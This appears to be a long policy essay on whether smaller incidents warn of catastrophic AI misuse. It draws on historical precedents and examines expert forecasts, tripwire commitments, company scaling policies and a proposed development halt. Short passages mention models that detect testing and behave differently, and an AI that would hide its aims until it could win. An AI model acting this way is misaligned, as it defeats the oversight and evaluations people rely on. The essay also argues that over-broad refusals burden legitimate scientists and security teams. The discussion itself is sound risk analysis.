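In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people became ill, and five of them died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, who died in 2008 before he could stand trial. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, one expert with access to a good laboratory killed people with anthrax, which the rich cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to do.

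The anthrax letters of 2001 went out in two batches, the first to media organisations in September and the second to two senators on 9 October. The first could have warned of the second, but hardly anyone recognised it in time. Doctors in Florida diagnosed a case on 4 October, but investigators had not yet found a letter. According to *Laboratory Response to Anthrax Bioterrorism, New York City, 2001*, one media company had put an early letter in its hate-mail file, and the city's laboratory did not identify anthrax in a letter until 12 October.

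By 12 October the second batch had already passed through a sorting centre in New Jersey. *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* reports that 170 people worked in the sorting area on the shift when it came through, and two of them developed inhalational anthrax, the most dangerous form.

Jefferson and colleagues count only one other confirmed biological terrorist attack on people. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with *Salmonella* to keep voters away from a local election. Hundreds of people fell ill, and health officials at first blamed restaurant workers. About a year later, after Rajneesh had accused his own deputies, officials learned that the contamination was deliberate.

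None of the three caused mass death, so they can't show whether a biological catastrophe would follow smaller attacks. Such attacks have been rare, with about one perpetrator a decade in the thirty years before Jefferson and colleagues wrote. If attempts stayed that rare and AI made small attacks possible two years before large ones, the chance of a small attack in those two years would be about 18%.

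### Computer worms

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The worm exploited software flaws and weak passwords, and it kept reinfecting the same machines until they became too slow to use. It destroyed no files. A common but rough estimate puts its reach at 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Within weeks the US defence research agency DARPA funded a team to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

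Smaller incidents had come first even then. Researchers at Xerox had lost control of an experimental worm by 1982, and a Christmas greeting that forwarded itself had clogged IBM's network in 1987.

The worst outbreaks came more than a decade later. In July 2001, Code Red infected about 360,000 machines in under 14 hours. In January 2003, Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Nobody could respond to Slammer while it was spreading that fast, but there had been plenty of time to prepare for both worms. Microsoft had published fixes for the flaws they used one month before Code Red and six months before Slammer.

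In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that worms caused billions of dollars in damage. They credit the recovery to safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster installation of fixes, and rewards for people who report flaws, none of which required restricting who could use a computer. They accept that government action could plausibly have reduced the harm in the meantime.

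That account is broadly right, but the recovery was slow and incomplete. Microsoft made security a company-wide priority only in January 2002, more than 13 years after the Morris worm and six months after Code Red. In 2017 the NotPetya worm spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, and the US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Society could tolerate learning this way because the losses from worms were mostly financial and companies could rebuild their systems, but an equally slow response to a contagious disease would kill people.

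### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest precedent for a sudden jump in destructive power. In a small piece of uranium, too many neutrons escape to sustain a chain reaction. Above a certain mass, each split atom causes more than one other to split, and the reaction grows. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, some 2,000 times that of the largest conventional bomb of the war. No one had used a smaller nuclear weapon in war, and the only full test was held in secret three weeks earlier.

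Physicists calculated that an atomic bomb was possible years before one was tested. In March 1940, fifteen months after chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 could explode with the force of thousands of tons of dynamite. They greatly underestimated the amount needed, which is about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere, but they were right that a critical mass existed and that a bomb was feasible. The force was still hard to predict five years later. Before the first test, scientists at Los Alamos placed bets that ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and the result was a little over 20,000.

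Theoretical work showed more than five years before the bombing of Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built, but only people inside secret programmes knew this, and they used the knowledge to build one. Hiroshima's residents had no warning, and a regulator who waited for smaller nuclear attacks would have seen none before the city was destroyed.

The atomic bomb increased the power of a single weapon more than the number of deaths in an attack. In March 1945, about 280 American bombers burned much of Tokyo with ordinary incendiaries and killed perhaps 100,000 people. Five months later, one aircraft killed a comparable number at Hiroshima with a single bomb. AI might have a similar effect if it let one person do what had previously required a large organisation.

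No comparable theory exists for AI. The models of attack chains and self-copying agents can describe the shape of a threshold, but nobody can use them to calculate where it is, as Frisch and Peierls tried to do for uranium.

### Heinrich's ratio and the Texas City refinery

Industrial safety managers have long expected many small accidents before a large one. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many managers concluded that they could prevent disasters by preventing minor injuries. Later critics could not find the records behind his figures.

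The more serious problem is that the ratio combines accidents with different causes. Suppose a refinery has 100 falls and cuts a year and an explosion every 50 years. Better boots and handrails could prevent 80 of those injuries a year without making an explosion any less likely.

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which erupted from a vent stack and exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board found that in 2004 the refinery had recorded its lowest injury rate ever, about a third of the industry average. Three workers had died there that year, but the official rate counts injuries and illnesses, not deaths.

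BP commissioned a separate inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker. Izundu, in the Oil & Gas Journal, quotes its finding that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. In a summary for its own sites, the US Department of Energy (2007) wrote that BP's reliance on those rates had created "a false sense of confidence".

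Earlier incidents gave a much better warning. Between 1994 and 2004, the same vent system had eight serious incidents, of which two were fires and six were clouds of flammable vapour at or near ground level. In 15 of the 19 previous startups, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range that its gauge could measure. CSB had to piece the incident history together from logbooks, interviews and fire department records, because three of the eight incidents were in no database and managers had recorded others only as pollution. According to CSB's summary, nobody investigated the eight incidents, but an appendix lists two investigations. After one of them, the refinery's previous owner left four of nine planned actions unfinished.

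Six clouds had drifted away without igniting. Even if each had a one in ten chance of igniting, there was about a 53% chance that none of them would. Managers who judged the danger by the damage so far could easily have underestimated it.

### Scoring near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which dates from 1979, tries to correct for luck by estimating how close each event at a nuclear plant came to damaging the reactor core. Analysts enter the actual failures into a model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. They call an event a precursor if that chance, or the increase in it, is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

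Suppose a reactor has three independent safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time when needed. The chance of core damage is one in 10,000 after an event that disables one safeguard, and one in 100 after an event that disables two. If the remaining safeguards work, neither event harms anyone, so both would look the same in a count of injuries, even though the second was 100 times as likely to lead to core damage.

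A smaller incident with the same combination of faults preceded the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor urged the company to warn other plants, but no effective warning reached them.

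The method depends on a good model of how a plant can fail, and the score can be badly wrong if the model omits something. Nuclear engineers have detailed plans of every pump and valve. To score the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026, an analyst would need to know how likely the agents were to get past each remaining barrier, and nobody has reliable figures for that.

### What made a precursor usable

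| Larger event | Smaller event before it | Who understood the danger | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway attack, 1995 | Sarin attack in Matsumoto | Police, by November 1994 | 9 months |
| Second batch of anthrax letters, 2001 | First batch | Almost nobody | 3 weeks |
| Code Red worm, 2001 | Morris worm | Security researchers | Over 12 years |
| Texas City explosion, 2005 | Eight incidents at the same vent system | Some of BP's engineers | 11 years from the first |
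| Hiroshima, 1945 | None in war | Physicists, by calculation | Over 5 years from the first calculation |

A small event was useful as a warning only if it shared a cause with the large one. At Texas City, this was true of the vapour clouds but not of the falls and cuts. Somebody also had to recognise the warning, which was the hardest part in biology, where officials mistook one attack for a bad smell and blamed another on poor kitchen hygiene. There also had to be enough time to respond. Three weeks was too short for the anthrax letters, and a new AI model may follow the last one within a few months.

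Even when a precursor met all three conditions, people often failed to act. The Japanese police had four months to act after they found sarin residue. In 2002, engineers at BP proposed connecting the vent system to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. Acting would have meant accepting an immediate and definite burden to prevent harm that might never happen.

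The table exaggerates how often people ignore warnings, because it lists only disasters that happened. If a refinery fixed its vent after the first vapour cloud and never exploded, few people outside the industry would have heard of it. The table probably also exaggerates how often warnings come before disasters. Almost any large plant has had some leaks, and investigators search a refinery's history far more thoroughly if it has been destroyed than if it is still running.

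Four of the five larger events had a smaller one first. The five are not a random sample, since nuclear weapons were chosen as the famous exception. Even if the sample were random, the true share of larger events without a smaller one first could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. The cases are good evidence that both patterns occur, but they can't be used to estimate how likely either is for AI.

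## Acting before any incident: forecasts, capability tests and resilience

No theory can predict where the harm threshold for AI lies, so governments and companies that want to act before an incident have to rely on expert forecasts and tests of each new model. They can also build defences that would help wherever the threshold is.

### A forecast overtaken within months

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises what the Forecasting Research Institute calls the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

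The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. Most of the panel expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The panel was therefore wrong about the timing by at least five years. Its estimate of the risk is much harder to check. The chance of ten years passing without such an epidemic is 86% if the annual risk is 1.5%, and 97% if it is 0.3%, so even a decade without one would only slightly favour the lower figure.

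Taken literally, the forecast and o3's score together imply a 1.5% risk for 2028. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel later in 2025, the median estimate was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader class of outbreaks. The panel members who answered again after learning the result of Active Site's laboratory trial lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The second panel may have been more sceptical. Forecasters may also have decided that the test meant less than they had thought, because a model had passed it and nothing had happened. Active Site's result gives that view some support. But a regulator who had planned to act at 1.5% would have seen the estimate stay at 0.3% even after AI had met the condition that was supposed to raise it.

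The forecasts behind the medians also vary widely. The middle half of estimates from Parry's panel ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Righetti's estimate that AI could raise the yearly risk from lone attackers from 0.15% to 1.0% draws partly on a forecasting survey and on interviews with experts, so it is not fully separate support for the first panel.

### Whether experts expect a step or a slope

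Parry's panel also estimated the risk of a major outbreak if later trials found higher success rates among novices using AI. The median forecaster put the risk at 0.3% if 5% of them completed the core laboratory tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The estimate rose almost linearly, by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of novice success.

Someone who firmly believed in a step could have given the same answers. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the risk jumps from 0.2% to 2.4% at a single rate of novice success, but considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. At a success rate of 25%, she sees a one in four chance that the jump has already happened, so she puts the risk at 0.75%. She would put it at 0.31% for a success rate of 5%, and at 1.3% for a success rate of 50%. These numbers match the panel's medians almost exactly. To distinguish the two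 beliefs, a survey would have to ask about the shape directly, such as how likely the risk is to triple between one level and the next.

The straight line also relates risk to novices' success rate, not to the ability of AI models. If one new model raised that rate from 5% to 50%, the risk would jump. The panel did not expect this. Its median forecast for novices with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030. But forecasters have overestimated AI's help in the laboratory and underestimated its progress on written tests, so it is hard to know whether these forecasts are too high or too low.

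Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks ranging from phishing to espionage. They wanted to estimate how the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage would change as AI solved harder tasks from two security benchmarks. Human experts made these estimates for only one model, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

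In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 raised expected losses. AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised them further. The human experts expected the risk to rise with each harder task. The simulated experts often described a more abrupt rise, with attackers becoming much more capable once they got past narrow bottlenecks. According to their responses about attacks on large infrastructure, current AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but AI that could solve every task probably could.

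These remarks are weak evidence, because a language model playing an expert may only be repeating an idea common in its training data. The human estimates deserve more weight, but they cover just five levels of difficulty on each benchmark, and a sharp rise between two levels would look the same as a gradual one. As the tasks got harder, the experts also disagreed more in their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

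An advantage of numerical models is that people can check them. In their companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, the modellers should look for the mistake. This check can reveal only large errors. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under California's law on advanced AI, an incident that does more than $1 billion of damage counts as catastrophic. An extra $1 billion a year would be 0.2% of the estimated total, too little to detect by comparing one year's total with the next.

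### Tripwires and if-then commitments

Even with a reliable forecast, a company would still have to decide what to do when a model reaches a dangerous level. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes making that decision in advance. A *tripwire* is an ability that would make strong and possibly costly safeguards necessary. An *if-then commitment* is a company's promise to have particular safeguards in place if a model has that ability, and to delay development or release if they are not ready.

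Karnofsky reserves tripwires for dangers that could do enormous damage and take a lot of preparation to prevent. His rough standard is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He leaves out large-scale fraud because early cases might lead banks to improve their defences before the losses became too great. In effect, he uses tripwires where he does not trust precursor incidents to prompt a response in time. His six candidates cover chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, cyberattacks and AI research, but not autonomous replication.

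Karnofsky suggests using *limit evals*, the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, to find out whether a model has crossed a tripwire. In one example, a model guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Such tests are slow and expensive, so companies would mostly use cheaper tests of abilities that the limit eval also requires. A model that fails one of these would probably fail the limit eval too. If it passes, the company has learned little and needs a harder test. Once a model passes the limit eval itself, no practical test could show that it is safe, and Karnofsky thinks companies should then act as though it may well have the dangerous ability.

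Active Site's trial is among the closest things to a limit eval that anyone has run. Developers released four new models during its eight weeks of laboratory work. An if-then commitment that depended on such a trial could end up applying to outdated models, unless the company held back new ones while it waited.

### How three companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two weapons thresholds. The lower one covers AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

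According to Karnofsky, OpenAI and Google had biological thresholds in late 2024 that were much like Anthropic's lower one, which concerns helping people with little or no expertise. The three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks differ more. The table paraphrases the wording that Anterola and colleagues collected in July 2026.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
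| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Tests of attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a stated goal alone | Much harder tests of attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | An estimate of harm |
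| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | None |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if few attackers could access it. Measuring ability is easier, but it leaves out who can use the model. Estimating harm takes this into account, but experts' estimates of this kind differ by a factor of ten or more.

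Anthropic said in an earlier version that advanced cyberattack skills could pose serious risks but that it was not yet clear where to set the threshold. It dropped the category in February 2026 without settling the question. In October 2024, it had already turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer thought the level it had first chosen required stronger safeguards. The current list of thresholds has no separate entry for replication.

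Threshold definitions have also changed as models came closer to meeting them. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It revised its higher weapons threshold in May. OpenAI's definitions may change too, since Axios reported in August that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

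Corrections like these can be improvements, since a threshold that nobody can measure is of little use. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has corrected a mistake or loosened a rule so that it can release its next model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without defining them. US aviation rules, by comparison, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

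The law may discourage companies from making their published policies more precise, because each specific promise is one they could be fined for breaking. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy.

### Safeguards without a clear answer

Anthropic has acknowledged that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower biological threshold. Righetti found that written tests no longer settle the question. Anthropic also has this difficulty with AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its then-current threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

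Companies have sometimes acted before they were sure a model was dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. These protections include filters on dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and better security for the model's weights. In February 2026 OpenAI took a similar precaution by treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber risk.

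This is a sensible way to deal with an unknown harm threshold. A filter introduced too early will refuse some scientists' harmless questions, but the company can relax it later, whereas it may not be able to undo the harm from introducing the filter too late. A company can take this kind of precaution only if it has already built the safeguards and can afford to run them.

A company's written policy is also a poor guide to how cautious it will be. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards against misuse. The two models did about equally well on AISI's 32-step attack. OpenAI's policy had two cyber thresholds and Anthropic's had none, so a reader of the policies alone might have expected Anthropic to be less restrictive.

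### What the tests can miss

A test measures only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of a model, a process called *elicitation*. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But attackers have more time than testers and can keep improving their methods after a model is released. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently than they would in real use.

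Companies can allow for such errors by setting the policy threshold well below the suspected harm threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of its models. In the 2024 review, the company admitted that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish this margin and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It accepted the uncertainty because abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

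The margin needed between the policy threshold and the harm threshold depends mostly on whether the company is willing to delay releases until safeguards are ready. Suppose each generation of models gains 10 points on a scale of ability, and new safeguards take two generations to build. If a company starts building them when a model crosses the policy threshold and keeps releasing models in the meantime, it may release models up to 20 points above that threshold without the safeguards. If its tests also underestimate ability by 5 points, the policy threshold has to be at least 25 points below the harm threshold. Nobody can check that the margin is large enough, because the location of the harm threshold is unknown.

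A company that holds back each model until the safeguards are ready needs a margin of only 5 points, to cover what its tests miss, even if harm goes from negligible to severe with a single new model. A credible promise to delay therefore protects against jumps that would leave no time to learn from incidents.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy that removed the pledge to pause.

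Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Both promises apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so crossing a weapons threshold alone would not trigger either. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it did pause some of its riskier training in summer 2026.

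Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. In its view, if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. If the leading company is three months ahead of the next one, a pause by the leader alone can delay the first dangerous model by at most three months. If the company is not in the lead, its pause doesn't delay that model.

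A pause could still reduce the number of dangerous models in use and might make it easier for other companies to pause. But if every company reasons as Anthropic does, all of them will cross a real harm threshold with little slowing. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The old pledge was therefore less binding than many people believed, and it was weakest in a close race, when a company would be most tempted to break it.

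### Resilience without knowing the threshold

Kapoor and Narayanan would rely mainly on defences outside the AI model. These defences work even when nobody knows where the harm threshold is. Cleaner indoor air slows an epidemic whether it started with a terrorist attack, a laboratory accident or an infected animal. A company that fixes security flaws in its software is safer from human attackers and from both open and closed AI models.

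The Forecasting Research Institute's study suggests how much such defences could achieve, though it combined them with safeguards on the models. When the experts imagined that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their best models closed and made the safeguards hard to bypass, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Each of the epidemics in question would kill more than 100,000 people, so on those figures the measures would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. If such an epidemic cost $1 trillion, the measures would be worth up to $8.5 billion a year.

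The 0.4% estimate applies to a world where the best models are closed. Screening DNA orders matters more where capable open models such as Kimi K3 are available, because it works even when an attacker's AI model has no safeguards.

If the harm threshold is real and close, the main problem with resilience is that it takes a long time to build. Microsoft made security a priority more than 13 years after the first major internet worm, and cities can't replace the ventilation in their schools and offices in the few months between generations of models. People also tend to pay for such defences after a disaster, so a long quiet period would leave the defences underfunded when they were most needed. Defences that are good enough against criminals may also fail against an AI system that looks for gaps in them.

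Most spending on resilience is useful even if there is no capability threshold beyond which harm comes suddenly. Air filters reduce the spread of flu, and secure software reduces ordinary cybercrime. Governments could still overspend on measures that help only against rare dangers.

### Safeguards triggered by tests

Triggered safeguards impose little burden until a model nears a dangerous level, and they can take effect within one model generation. They can also work against a sudden jump in capabilities that follows no warning incident, because testers can examine a model before its public release. They are probably the best protection available against people misusing closed models when time is short.

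Open models limit how long that protection lasts. If the three-month gap between closed and open models on AISI's 32-step attack is typical, safeguards on closed models delay the danger by only a few months. That delay is useful if others use it to fix software or start screening orders, but it is far too short for most of the slower defences. A government could also require tests before anyone publishes a model's weights. That would prevent the problem for models the government can regulate, but it would leave researchers and small companies with fewer open models.

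When a policy threshold doesn't match a real one, the restrictions mostly burden legitimate users. Biologists lose access to tools that could help them develop vaccines, and security teams get refusals when they try to test their own networks. Companies can reduce this burden by giving vetted users fuller access. Anterola and colleagues account for such arrangements by multiplying the expected harm by a number that depends on how a company releases a model. The number is 1 for ordinary public access, less than 1 for access limited to trusted users, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. They chose these numbers themselves, and they consider the evidence on how well release conditions work to be the weakest part of their calculations.

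### Halting development early

MIRI's proposed halt addresses the case that the other two responses handle worst, in which a sufficiently capable AI system would wait to act until it could win. Tests might not reveal such a system's aims, and ordinary defences might not stop it. The only safe course would be to stop development before anyone built it, and to stop early because nobody knows how close that point is. If MIRI is right about the danger, even a long and expensive halt would be worth it.

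A halt would have to include every developer able to reach the threshold. If only the more careful countries joined, the others could still cross it, possibly with worse safeguards. A halt also wouldn't recall the open models that people have already downloaded, and criminals could keep building better tools around them, as they did with ARTEX. People would still need the other two responses to address biological and cyber misuse of existing models.

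If there is no such threshold, a halt would be by far the most harmful mistake of the three. For as long as it lasted, people would go without new medical treatments and other benefits, and defenders would lack better tools for finding flaws in software. A halt would also keep people from learning how more capable systems behave, which is some of the evidence that could show the halt was unnecessary.

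Suppose a worldwide halt costs $1 trillion a year in lost benefits, and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The halt is worth its cost only if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 1 percentage point. Safeguards that cost $10 billion a year need to lower it by only 0.01 percentage points. Someone who thinks the yearly chance is 0.1% should pay for the safeguards and reject the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, so for them the benefits of a halt far exceed its costs. But experts' estimates for a deadly epidemic, a much better understood danger, differ by a factor of 200. Disagreement that large about AI would be more than enough to change whether a halt is worth its cost.

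In practice the three positions overlap. If all the leading developers kept an if-then commitment, a test result could trigger a temporary halt. The remaining disagreement is largely about who has to prove what. Narayanan would accept a pause only on strong evidence of danger, while MIRI would stop now and require strong evidence of safety before anyone continued. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry fall between the two. Developers could continue until a model crosses a policy threshold, and would then have to make a strong argument that it will not contribute to a catastrophe.
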